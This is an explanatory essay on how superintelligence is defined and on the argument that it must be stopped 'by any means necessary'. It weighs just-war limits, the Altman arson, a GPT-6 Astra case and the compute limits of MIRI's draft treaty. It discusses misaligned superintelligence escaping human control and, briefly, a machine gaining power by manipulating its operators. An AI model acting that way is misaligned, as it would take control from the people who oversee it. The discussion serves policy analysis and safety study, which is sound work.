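# Superintelligence: how it is defined, and whether it must be stopped by any means necessary

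## What the claim says and what it assumes

A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds human beings at nearly all cognitive tasks. The word now almost always refers to a machine, artificial superintelligence (ASI). Exact definitions differ, and Malo Bourgon said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that he does not think there is a standard one. Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He also said that most leading AI companies are on record as trying to build superintelligence. Some people who study the prospect expect it to end in human extinction, and it can seem to follow easily that a superintelligent system must be stopped by any means necessary.

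Politicians and executives now argue publicly about whether superintelligence must be stopped. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, published by Common Dreams, reports a 2026 post by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, saying that superintelligence "is arriving", along with new demands from members of Congress for a ban. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, the campaigner Andrea Miotti argues that governments should prohibit superintelligence worldwide because a system built in any country endangers every other. Miotti relies on legislation and agreements between states, so a person can hold that superintelligence must be stopped without calling for violence. The difficulty is with "by any means necessary", which people use to mean two very different things.

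### The strong claim and the limited claim

The strong claim is that any means that would stop a superintelligence is permissible, whatever harm it does and whoever uses it. This includes war and murder, if they would stop it.

The limited claim is that force is permissible only if it is necessary, proportionate, a last resort and used by a legitimate authority. Someone who holds this view could approve of an air raid on a data centre by a coalition of states that had tried everything else, but condemn an arsonist who attacked the same building on his own initiative.

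Few writers publicly endorse the strong claim. It appears more often as a forecast of what other people will think, or as an accusation. An early forecast comes from the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who expected humanity to divide over whether to build "artilects", his word for godlike artificial intellects. His 2008 paper *The Artilect War* calls the opponents Terrans and the supporters Cosmists. He predicts that the Terrans will reason that killing a few million Cosmists is better than losing billions of people, and that they must strike first because it will be too late once artilects exist. De Garis does not recommend this. He describes himself as torn about artilects and horrified by the war he foresees.

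Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, a commentary hostile to the AI safety movement, asks how anyone who believes in a truly existential threat can be content with op-eds and conference speeches when their ethics justifies more extreme responses to larger harms. On this view, people who believe superintelligence is such a threat are committed to the claim that it must be stopped by any means necessary, whether or not they admit it.

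A reporter at Futurism, a technology news site, used the phrase "by any means necessary" to sum up *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 TIME article by MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. The phrase was the reporter's own. Yudkowsky (2023) made a version of the limited claim. He asked for a multinational ban on large training runs, with states willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air if a country outside the agreement defied it. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he repeated that he meant the lawful force of states, used with conventional weapons after diplomacy had failed, and he rejected private violence outright.

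Much of the confusion comes from the word "necessary". In everyday speech, "whatever is necessary" permits anything that achieves the speaker's goal. Philosophers who write about self-defence use the word to limit what is permitted. Lazar (2012), an article on self-defence and war, lists four conditions on which they generally agree: the defender faces an unjustified threat, there is some reason to prefer the defender's interests to the attacker's, the force is proportionate to the threat, and the force is necessary to avert it. *Last Resort and Proportionality*, a handbook chapter on the ethics of war, applies the last condition to warfare, where military action is necessary when it is the least evil means of resistance.

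Suppose officials could halt a dangerous project either by cutting the power to a building or by bombing it. The licensing sense allows both, because both would work. The restricting sense also requires comparing the two, and it makes the bombing unnecessary because cutting the power is milder and would work just as well.

### The terms of the argument

An AI model of the current kind is a large collection of numbers that a computer combines with an input, such as a question or a picture, to produce an output. Engineers write a fairly small program that, as Yudkowsky describes it, adjusts hundreds of billions of these numbers until the model begins to talk like a person. This adjustment is called training, and one complete round of it is a training run. Because nobody writes the numbers by hand, a company can own a capable system without knowing in any detail why it behaves as it does.

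Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). "Compute" can also mean the specialised chips that carry out these operations. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI's technical governance team, frontier training currently takes many thousands of these chips, though this could change. The chips sit in data centres, which are large, use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide, so data centres appear in nearly every proposal for stopping superintelligence.

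Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Barnett and Scher give the example of a system that an employer could use in place of any human remote worker. Most writers expect AGI to come before superintelligence. The length of the gap depends largely on whether there is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the development of AI, the better systems that result speed it up further, and so on. The loop might involve only software running on existing chips, or it might also include chip design and production and eventually the whole economy. Barnett and Scher assume that AI will go from roughly human level to superhuman in less than a decade, and possibly much faster. If they are right, governments will have little time between the first clear warning and the arrival of superintelligence.

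An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers and humanity did not intend. Misalignment differs from misuse, in which the system helps its user do something terrible, such as build a biological weapon. The case for stopping superintelligence is based mainly on misalignment. Barnett and Scher also worry about misuse, war between great powers and permanent dictatorship, but they regard loss of control to a misaligned system as the default result of building superintelligence soon.

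An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Such a collapse would include a world in which people survive but have no say over their future and no way to regain it.

### The argument in six steps

With these terms in hand, the reasoning that leads from a dangerous machine to drastic action looks like this:

1. People can identify a superintelligence, or a project about to produce one, in time.
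2. It would probably kill humanity or permanently disempower it.
3. A harm of that size justifies drastic action.
4. The action would work.
5. Nothing milder would work.
6. The actor is entitled to take the action.

The opening step depends heavily on the words "in time." De Garis's Terrans strike before any artilect exists because they expect to lose to a finished one. Anyone who follows their logic acts only against projects that might produce a superintelligence, and so has to act on a forecast.

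The prediction that superintelligence would be lethal is usually about one built soon, with present methods and present understanding. In *The Problem* (2024), research scientists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect an "unprecedented catastrophe" if somebody develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Barnett and Scher want a moratorium that lasts until researchers know how to build such systems safely, which could take decades. Neither document claims that every possible superintelligence would be deadly.

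The third step, unlike the first two, moves from a factual claim about danger to a claim about what is morally permitted. Two people could accept the earlier steps and agree completely on how likely extinction is, yet disagree about this one. One might hold that some acts are wrong however many lives depend on them, while the other might agree with the Terrans that a few million deaths are justified if they save billions of lives.

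Whether the action would work is a separate question that is easy to overlook. Yudkowsky gives the example of a parent whose child may have cancer. He argues that no degree of certainty about the diagnosis would be a reason to kill puppies, because killing puppies does not cure cancer. "Work" also needs a definition. An attack that delays one laboratory by six months has worked in one sense, but it has not prevented superintelligence if another laboratory builds it.

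The claim that nothing milder would work has to be checked against the alternatives. Barnett and Scher prefer an internationally coordinated halt, and they list its political and technical feasibility among the assumptions that readers may dispute. If both assumptions hold, an agreement between governments might achieve what advocates of a unilateral attack say only an attack can. That agreement would still need enforcement, so the alternative to an attack usually involves some force too.

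The last assumption is that whoever takes a measure is entitled to take it. A measure can be effective, and even the mildest available, without everyone being entitled to take it. For example, a man's neighbour may not lock him in a cellar, even when a court may imprison him.

The argument needs all six steps, so someone who is 80 per cent confident of each step, given the earlier ones, should be about 26 per cent confident of all six (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). People disagree about whether that is enough to act on. That question is part of the third step, because someone who thinks the size of the harm makes up for doubt will be willing to act on less confidence.

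A failure at any step defeats the strong claim. If nobody can recognise the system in time, or if it would not be lethal, there is no emergency to justify using any means. If the action would not work, there is no effective means to permit. The strong claim also covers every effective means and every actor, so a single exception refutes it. One exception is a bombing that would succeed but that a treaty would have made unnecessary. Another is an effective act by someone with no right to commit it.

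The limited claim differs in that it includes several of the steps as conditions. It is modelled on the ethics of war. *Ethics of War Pt II* (Begby, Reichberg and Syse, 2012) gives the criteria for going to war that most accounts contain: just cause, legitimate authority, right intention, proportionality, a reasonable hope of success and last resort. Legitimate authority corresponds to the actor's entitlement, proportionality to the weighing of drastic action against the harm, and last resort to the absence of anything milder. *The Last of Last Resort* (Aloyo, 2014) holds that, in the most plausible version of last resort, a government must first exhaust every peaceful option with a reasonable chance of success. Hope of success is not a separate condition among the limited claim's four, but proportionality covers it. *Proportionality and Necessity* (Hurka) argues that a war with little chance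 of achieving its goods does harm out of proportion to its expected benefits, so a test of proportionality already contains a test of effectiveness.

Somebody can therefore accept the limited claim and never find an occasion to use it. If a treaty would be enough, or if the strike would fail, the claim does not permit the strike. The claim also assumes two things that its conditions do not establish, that officials can tell which project is about to produce a superintelligence and that the result would be lethal. An authority that was wrong about either could follow every rule in good faith and still bomb a harmless building.

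### What to stop, and who would stop it

"Stopping a superintelligence" can refer to at least five targets:

- **A running system.** The software already exists and is at work, perhaps in many copies on many machines.
- **A training run.** The model is still in the making. Interrupting the run leaves the chips, the building and the staff as they were.
- **A data centre.** Destroying it removes the chips, along with whatever else was running on them, and may kill the people who work there.
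- **A company.** A government can close it, seize it or forbid part of its business, while competitors carry on.
- **A person.** This may be an executive, an investor or a researcher.

Only a running system could be superintelligent. Most proposals concern the other targets, which are things and people that might produce a superintelligence. The targets also differ in how an attack on them would affect people. *You Can't Trust Violence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes violence against property from violence against people, and notes that the protest group Stop AI counts both as violence. Yudkowsky's article in TIME was about training runs, clusters of chips and a rogue data centre, and the airstrike it mentioned would be on a building.

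The actor could be a coalition of states, a single state or a private person. In Barnett and Scher's moratorium, the participating countries enforce the rules collectively. They also describe great powers separately holding back one another's AI projects by sabotage or the threat of it, a strategy they call reckless. Private people lack the standing of states, but some may act anyway. In April 2026 somebody firebombed the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Ticong (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* that the suspect had repeatedly written about that danger.

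Which steps of the argument are in question depends on both the target and who attacks it. Suppose a coalition destroys a data centre after months of warnings, or a lone bomber destroys it overnight. The danger is the same in both cases. But the coalition, unlike the bomber, may be able to stop the work from starting again elsewhere. It has also had the chance to try milder measures and may have some authority to act. On the strong claim, both attacks are permissible if both would stop the superintelligence.

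## How superintelligence has been defined

Identifying a superintelligence, or a project about to produce one, requires some idea of what counts as superintelligent. Most definitions describe a machine that is far better than people at thinking. They differ on which people it must outperform, at which tasks and by how much, largely because writers have wanted the word for different purposes.

### From Good to Bostrom

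The British mathematician I. J. Good gave an early and much-quoted definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of these activities, he concluded that such a machine would set off an "intelligence explosion".

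Good wanted to persuade readers that such a machine would be worth its enormous cost. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early, which is nearly the opposite of claiming that it must be stopped. Starting from an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, he suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", though he admitted that "the sign is uncertain". He also said the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, but only if it were docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

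His argument does not require a machine that meets his full definition. A machine that far surpassed every engineer at designing machines could start the explosion even if it was hopeless at diplomacy and poetry, and therefore not ultraintelligent. Anyone who fears the explosion therefore has a reason to worry about systems that fall short of the definition.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills, wisdom and creative work in science among these fields. He was arguing that superhuman AI would probably arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century, and he did not want this forecast to depend on how people built it. A superintelligence could therefore be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured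 brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because he did not regard them as intellects and because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are worse than a single person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation in real time.

Bostrom's wording changed over the years. In *Superintelligence*, a short 2009 essay, he wrote of a general intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". His 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, gives two definitions, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" and intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Wilks (2019) quotes and criticises the second definition.

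These definitions differ more than they seem to. "Many" domains is a weaker requirement than "virtually all", and "humans" is a vaguer standard than "the best human brains". The 1998 definition also requires wisdom. The book's definition does not, and the book describes a possible superintelligence that solves problems brilliantly across many domains but still gets the most important questions wrong, for example by neglecting risks to its own survival. This matters to the argument for stopping superintelligence, because if a superintelligence had to be wise by definition, it would be harder to imagine one destroying everyone by mistake.

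### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book also distinguishes three forms that a superintelligence could take.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. One example would be a detailed computer copy of a human brain that runs thousands of times faster than the original. The outside world would seem very slow to such a mind. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on the book, mentions that the mind might cope by having a tiny body or living in a virtual world.

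A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. Bostrom illustrates this with MegaEarth, a planet with present-day communications and a million times Earth's population. If one person in ten billion is a scientific genius as great as Newton, MegaEarth would have about 700,000 of them alive at once. Bostrom defines superintelligence relative to human abilities in the early twenty-first century, and notes that modern civilisation might already qualify if the baseline were prehistoric humanity.

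A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much smarter. Bostrom compares the gap to the one between humans and elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. No number of chimpanzees would ever produce a proof in number theory, and some problems may be similarly beyond any number of humans.

Speed helps most with long chains of steps that have to happen in order, and numbers help with work that can be divided up. Bostrom expected quality to be the most capable of the three forms, though he called this sense of "most capable" vague. He also thought that any of the three could in time develop the technology to create the others.

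Yorick Wilks, an AI researcher, argued that speed cannot be sufficient for superintelligence, because very fast calculators have existed for decades and nobody thinks them intelligent. He also saw no reason why greater speed should lead to greater quality, since the two are independent and, in his view, progress in AI had come from better theories and algorithms and from larger capacity. The calculator example does not apply to Bostrom's speed superintelligence, which is a complete human-level mind that runs fast. On quality, Bostrom claimed only that fast researchers would work out sooner how to build a cleverer mind. Another of Wilks's objections is harder to answer. He imagined reading through a telephone directory with a superfast mind while his hands still turned the pages at the ordinary speed. A thousandfold advantage in thinking gives a much smaller advantage wherever the work has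 to wait for hands, laboratories or other people.

A similar doubt applies to the collective form, because adding more people may not add much capability. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* reported, from a comparison of four lists of important advances, that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists grew by about as much. On those figures, the extra scientists added almost nothing to total output, which the commenter blamed on poor organisation. Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, thought that researchers had already made the easy discoveries. The calculation is weak evidence because it is unpublished and comes from a forum discussion, but either explanation would make MegaEarth less impressive than its population suggests.

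Copies of an AI system might escape some of these limits. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), points out that developers can duplicate a program along with everything it has learned, and that the copies can share new experience directly, whereas human scientists have to write and read papers. This would help with the problem of organisation, but less with a shortage of easy discoveries.

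### Definitions for measuring progress and for making policy

*Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, proposed a common scale for researchers to measure progress. It ranks systems by how many skilled adults they can outperform. The top level for general systems, labelled artificial superintelligence, requires outperforming 100 per cent of humans on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system only slightly better than every living person at those tasks would reach this level.

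Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar. Two of them, Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe, also worked on *Levels of AGI*, but the newer report concerns what comes after human-level AI, so it needs a superintelligence that is clearly distinct from AGI. The report takes its theoretical grounding from a measure of intelligence that Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. In simplified notation, the score of an agent π is

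Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every task μ that a computer could in principle simulate, V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect to collect on that task, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves a task's weight, so a task whose description is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. The agent with the highest possible score, AIXI, marks the theoretical limit of intelligence. No computer can run it, or calculate the score exactly, and Genewein and colleagues do not apply the formula literally. They use it to support the idea that intelligence forms a continuum, on which AGI and superintelligence are regions some distance apart and nobody needs to draw an exact border.

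Their more concrete working definition is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The definition restricts the experts' technology because they might otherwise begin by building a superintelligence and let it solve the problem. No machine could then ever surpass humanity. A system that met this definition would still be subject to the limits of physics and computation, and the report describes superintelligence as "neither omniscient nor omnipotent".

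*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), written with governments in mind, defines superintelligence as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks" and treats it chiefly as a matter of national security. A country that alone possessed it might overwhelm its rivals as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs, and a country that lost control of it would endanger everybody. The definition doesn't specify which humans the AI must surpass, and the document is inconsistent about the margin. Its summary describes AI "surpassing humans in nearly every domain", without "vastly". This may not matter much for the paper's purposes, because a government that fears a rival's project will probably act before anyone has settled whether the resulting AI is superintelligent.

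The campaign for a ban produced a definition that far more people have signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Only the paragraph of context above the call defines the term, describing leading companies' goal of building superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) paraphrased this on 22 October as AI that is vastly more capable than humans, replacing "significantly" with "vastly" and dropping the range of tasks. Loose wording may help a petition attract signatures from people who would disagree over details, but it would be a serious defect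 in a law.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI divide the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it, where steering means choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome. They define a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every prediction or steering problem. They say "almost" because some tasks leave little room for improvement. A machine could be superintelligent without surpassing people at noughts and crosses, for example, because nobody can play it much better than a careful child. The book warns that a superintelligence would kill everyone, and the warning depends on its superior ability to predict and steer.

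Company executives have offered definitions too. Suleyman (2025), who runs Microsoft's AI division, describes superintelligence in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* as AI that can go far beyond human performance at all tasks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can do anything a person working remotely can do through a computer, such as ordering materials or directing experiments. This is the clearest example of a definition that requires the system to act.

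### How a system can satisfy one definition and fail another

The table compares the main definitions on four points: how many tasks the system must be good at, whom it must outperform, by how much, and whether it must have goals or act in the world.

| Definition | Breadth of tasks | Margin | Compared with | Goals or action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | All intellectual activities | Far | Any one person, however clever | Not required |
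| Bostrom, 1998 | Practically every field, including wisdom and social skills | Much smarter | The best human brains in each field | Not required |
| Bostrom's book, 2014 | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly | Humans, not further specified | Not required |
| *Levels of AGI*, 2023 | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Any | Every individual human | Not required; autonomy has its own scale |
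| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Almost every prediction and steering problem | Much | Any human | Must be able to steer towards outcomes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Nearly all cognitive tasks | Vastly | Humans, not further specified | Not required |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly | All humans, singly or together | Not required |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | A clear step above, and about ten times faster | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Not required; performance only |
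| Amodei (powerful AI) | Most relevant fields | Smarter | A Nobel Prize winner | Must act through a computer |

The definitions disagree most about whom a superintelligence must outperform. No human comes close to equalling the leading expert in every field, since even a great chemist is usually an amateur at law and music. But a system that did so without surpassing any of those experts would fail Good's definition and Bostrom's, because somebody in each field would be as good as the machine. Genewein and colleagues discuss roughly this case and place it between AGI and superintelligence. A system slightly better than each expert would satisfy the definition in *Levels of AGI*, although a university department might still outperform it.

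A large group can do much more than its best member could alone, such as build an airliner. None of the definitions explicitly uses all of humanity working together as its standard. Genewein and colleagues come closest, since their group can recruit from the entire human population. The Future of Life Institute's "all humans" could mean each human individually or everyone working together, and a system might meet the first standard for years without meeting the second.

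The breadth of a definition matters most when a system has one serious weakness. A machine that was unrivalled in science, engineering and strategy but bad at dealing with people would meet the version in Bostrom's book that requires "many very general" domains, but not his 1998 version, which includes social skills. That weakness might matter little to someone worried about new weapons, but it would matter a great deal if the machine were expected to gain power by manipulating its operators.

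Suppose instead that a company runs a million copies of a program that is only as capable as an ordinary office worker. No single copy is superintelligent under any of these definitions. If the copies work together well enough, they may be a collective superintelligence under Bostrom's 2014 account, and Genewein and colleagues explicitly allow one superintelligence to consist of millions of instances. Bostrom's 1998 definition would probably exclude the group because it is too much like a company, unless the copies were so tightly connected that they formed a single intellect. A rule against building a superintelligent model might not cover such a company.

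Finally, the definitions differ on whether a superintelligence must act. A program that only answered questions could meet Good's definition and that of Hendrycks and colleagues, because neither includes requirements about what the system wants or does. It would not meet Amodei's. It might still meet Yudkowsky and Soares's, since a program that answers "how could I win this election?" with a plan that works is solving a steering problem even if someone else carries out the plan.

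### GPT-6 Astra as a test case

In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of that year. Two results from that month suggest that its abilities are uneven.

The first is in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems maintained by the research institute Epoch AI. Its hardest tier contains research-level problems that would take a specialist a long time. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on this tier and then solved the one problem there that no AI had solved before.

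The other is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve all of them. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games, and the Standard one is the same for every developer's model. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a different harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view.

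So it matters whether "the system" means the model or the model with its usual equipment. The standard figure is better for comparing models. The higher figure seems more relevant to deciding whether something dangerous exists, because an owner who wanted results would use whatever equipment worked best. But even a perfect score would only show that Astra can do what people can already do.

Astra is therefore not ultraintelligent by Good's definition, which requires a machine to far surpass people at everything. Merely equalling them at one activity disqualifies it. *Levels of AGI* requires less, but the system must still outperform every human, and the abilities covered include learning unfamiliar tasks, at which Astra has shown no lead over people. The same result counts against Astra under Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, since a game with unknown rules is a small steering problem.

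Bostrom's 1998 definition is harder to apply because the two tests cover little of it. A near-perfect score on difficult problems is good evidence of mathematical skill, but it is no evidence of wisdom or social skills. It is also little evidence of scientific creativity, since someone else chose the problems and knew they had answers. Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence are no easier to apply. Astra writes faster than any person, but a speed superintelligence would have to do everything people do. A lead in mathematics alone is not quality superintelligence, and neither result measures what many copies could achieve together.

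The looser definitions are more open to interpretation. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with "humans", and an average human would probably score zero on the hardest FrontierMath problems. By that standard, one could say that Astra is already vastly better at many cognitive tasks, and the dispute would be over whether those tasks amount to "nearly all". Alexandr Wang co-wrote that definition, and his claim that superintelligence is arriving is easier to believe on this reading than on a stricter one. The Future of Life Institute's definition says "all humans", which rules out using the average person as the standard, and Astra does not meet it. Astra probably comes closest to meeting Amodei's description, because that description covers only most relevant fields and Astra can operate a computer, but a mathematics test cannot establish that Astra is better than a laureate in biology or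 literature.

Astra falls far short of Genewein and colleagues' standard overall, but perhaps not in every subject. Their list of recent AI achievements includes a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in one batch. According to The Next Web (2026), in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, those manuscripts came from an unreleased model, and OpenAI warned that results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors. If the main results are correct, an AI system has solved some problems on which a whole research field had made little progress. That would meet the standard for a few problems in one subject. Because the definition requires this for virtually all tasks, a machine can produce results that look superhuman long before it counts as a superintelligence.

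### Whether intelligence is one thing

Some critics object more fundamentally that the definitions treat intelligence as a quantity, like height, that a machine could have more and more of. They deny that any such quantity exists.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence is always adapted to a situation. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long, because it is specialised for a human body and upbringing. He also argued that most of what people can do comes from their civilisation, including its books, tools and institutions, and that people with exceptionally high IQs usually lead ordinary lives. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has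 had. By that measure, a program that plays superb chess after millions of games may be less intelligent than a child who learns the rules in an afternoon.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, criticize the step from intelligence to power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish a system's capability, meaning what it can do, from its power, meaning how far it can change its environment. They argue that humans came to dominate the planet through technology, rather than through steadily larger brains during recorded history, and that people can use AI as another such technology. If they are right, the important comparison is between an AI system and people with good AI tools of their own, and a machine could surpass every unaided human without having much power over anyone.

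One reply is that only performance matters. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by what a system can accomplish, and *Levels of AGI* also disregards how a system gets its results. A chemist who loses a contract to a machine has lost it even if the machine needed more practice than the chemist did. A performance-based definition also doesn't have to assume a single scale. If a system is better than the best human at mathematics, diplomacy, engineering and every other ability being compared, it is superior under any reasonable way of combining them. Bostrom made this point in 2009 when he described intelligence as a "panoply of cognitive capacities".

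This reply defeats the charge that superintelligence is incoherent, but it works less well when the system is worse than humans at some tasks. "Nearly all tasks" is only meaningful if tasks can be counted, and there is no natural way to count them, since mathematics might be one task or ten thousand. The Legg–Hutter score avoids counting by giving every task a weight, but the weights depend on the programming language used to measure the length of a description, and two very different sets of abilities can earn the same total. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may have jagged profiles, well above human level at some tasks and below it at others. There may be no definite answer to whether such a system is superintelligent.

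Chollet's measure is also still partly useful, because a program that performs well only on what it has practised would be poorly equipped for a conflict with humanity, which it could not have practised. A dangerous system would need to learn quickly in unfamiliar circumstances, and his tests try to measure that ability. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 are therefore more informative about danger than its much higher standing in mathematics, and the gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent shows how much a change in the surrounding software can affect the result.

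The objection about power needs a different answer, because most of the definitions do not mention power. Someone who defines superintelligence as superior performance at cognitive tasks has to argue separately that it could defeat anybody. Yudkowsky and Soares define it as a mind that is much better than any human at steering events towards its chosen outcomes. Such a mind will, almost by definition, tend to get its way when it competes with one person, although this leaves open how it would fare against billions of people with tools. Including more power in a definition makes it easier to show that a superintelligence would be dangerous, but harder to show that any particular company is about to build one.

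## Turning a definition into an enforceable threshold

The definitions so far describe what a finished system can do. A government that wants to ban superintelligence, or to bomb a project close to building it, has to act before there is a finished system to examine. Its inspectors will find chips, cables, electricity bills and perhaps some code, so they need a test they can apply to these.

Waiting until the system exists would make testing easier but a ban much harder to enforce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that a dangerous model can do harm simply by running, so governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would take more invasive measures. The paper is a draft treaty with commentary from MIRI's technical governance team, in which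 a coalition led by the United States and China halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The team would prefer to limit training by what the resulting system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, so the treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training instead.

### Article II of MIRI's draft agreement

Article II of the draft treaty defines ASI as any AI whose cognitive performance is so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The introduction to the same document uses a more ordinary definition that doesn't mention destruction, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Six months earlier, Barnett and Scher, who both worked on the draft, also made no mention of destruction when they described systems that substantially surpass humanity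 in all strategically relevant activities.

This wording makes superintelligence dangerous by definition, because a machine that could not destroy humanity would not be a superintelligence. But like other definitions that include power, it also makes it harder to show that anyone is about to build one.

The definition also covers only a system's ability to destroy humanity, but the argument for stopping superintelligence depends on the claim that it probably would. A perfectly obedient machine that could kill everyone if ordered to would count as ASI under Article II, as would a machine that could kill everyone but had no goal of doing so.

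Although the draft calls this an operational definition, nobody could safely carry out the test it describes, and the only conclusive positive result would leave nobody alive. In practice, officials would rely on a clause below it, which says that development beyond the treaty's limits on training that the treaty's technical body has not explicitly authorised "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An official applying this clause has to find out how many operations the developer used and whether the developer had permission, but does not have to judge how capable a system is or will become.

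Some countries' drug laws similarly presume that anyone caught with more than a certain quantity means to sell it. Prosecutors don't have to prove intent under these laws, which therefore catch some people who never meant to sell. Article II would also catch a university that trained an oversized protein-folding model without asking first. It gives the university no explicit way to rebut the presumption, though the treaty provides elsewhere for settling disputes, partly to avoid unnecessary use of the force that Article XII allows.

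The best defence of the presumption is that innocent developers could ask for permission. The technical body may exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work it considers safe, even above the limits, so a developer who goes ahead without authorisation has chosen not to use a lawful option. This defence is good for a company in a member state but weaker for a country that never joined, because the draft reserves supervised AI work for members and denies outsiders the chips for it. Such a country would be presumed guilty under a rule it had not accepted, and could get permission only by joining.

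### The limits and the reasons for them

The limits apply to training and to the chips that make it possible. The draft measures chips in H100-equivalents, a unit named after an Nvidia data-centre chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Activity | Level | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training a new model | From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
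| Training a new model | Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | The cluster must be in a declared facility, open to monitoring |

The cap on chips backs up the limits on training. At a realistic but optimistic rate of use, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. An undeclared cluster of that size could therefore reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴. To stop people from splitting a large cluster into small ones, the draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them or share a workload.

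Developers had already exceeded these limits when MIRI published them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times what the treaty would allow. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. By the middle of 2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using these models under the treaty, but a company that repeated DeepSeek's training run without authorisation would be treated as trying to build a superintelligence, even though nobody thinks DeepSeek-R1 is one.

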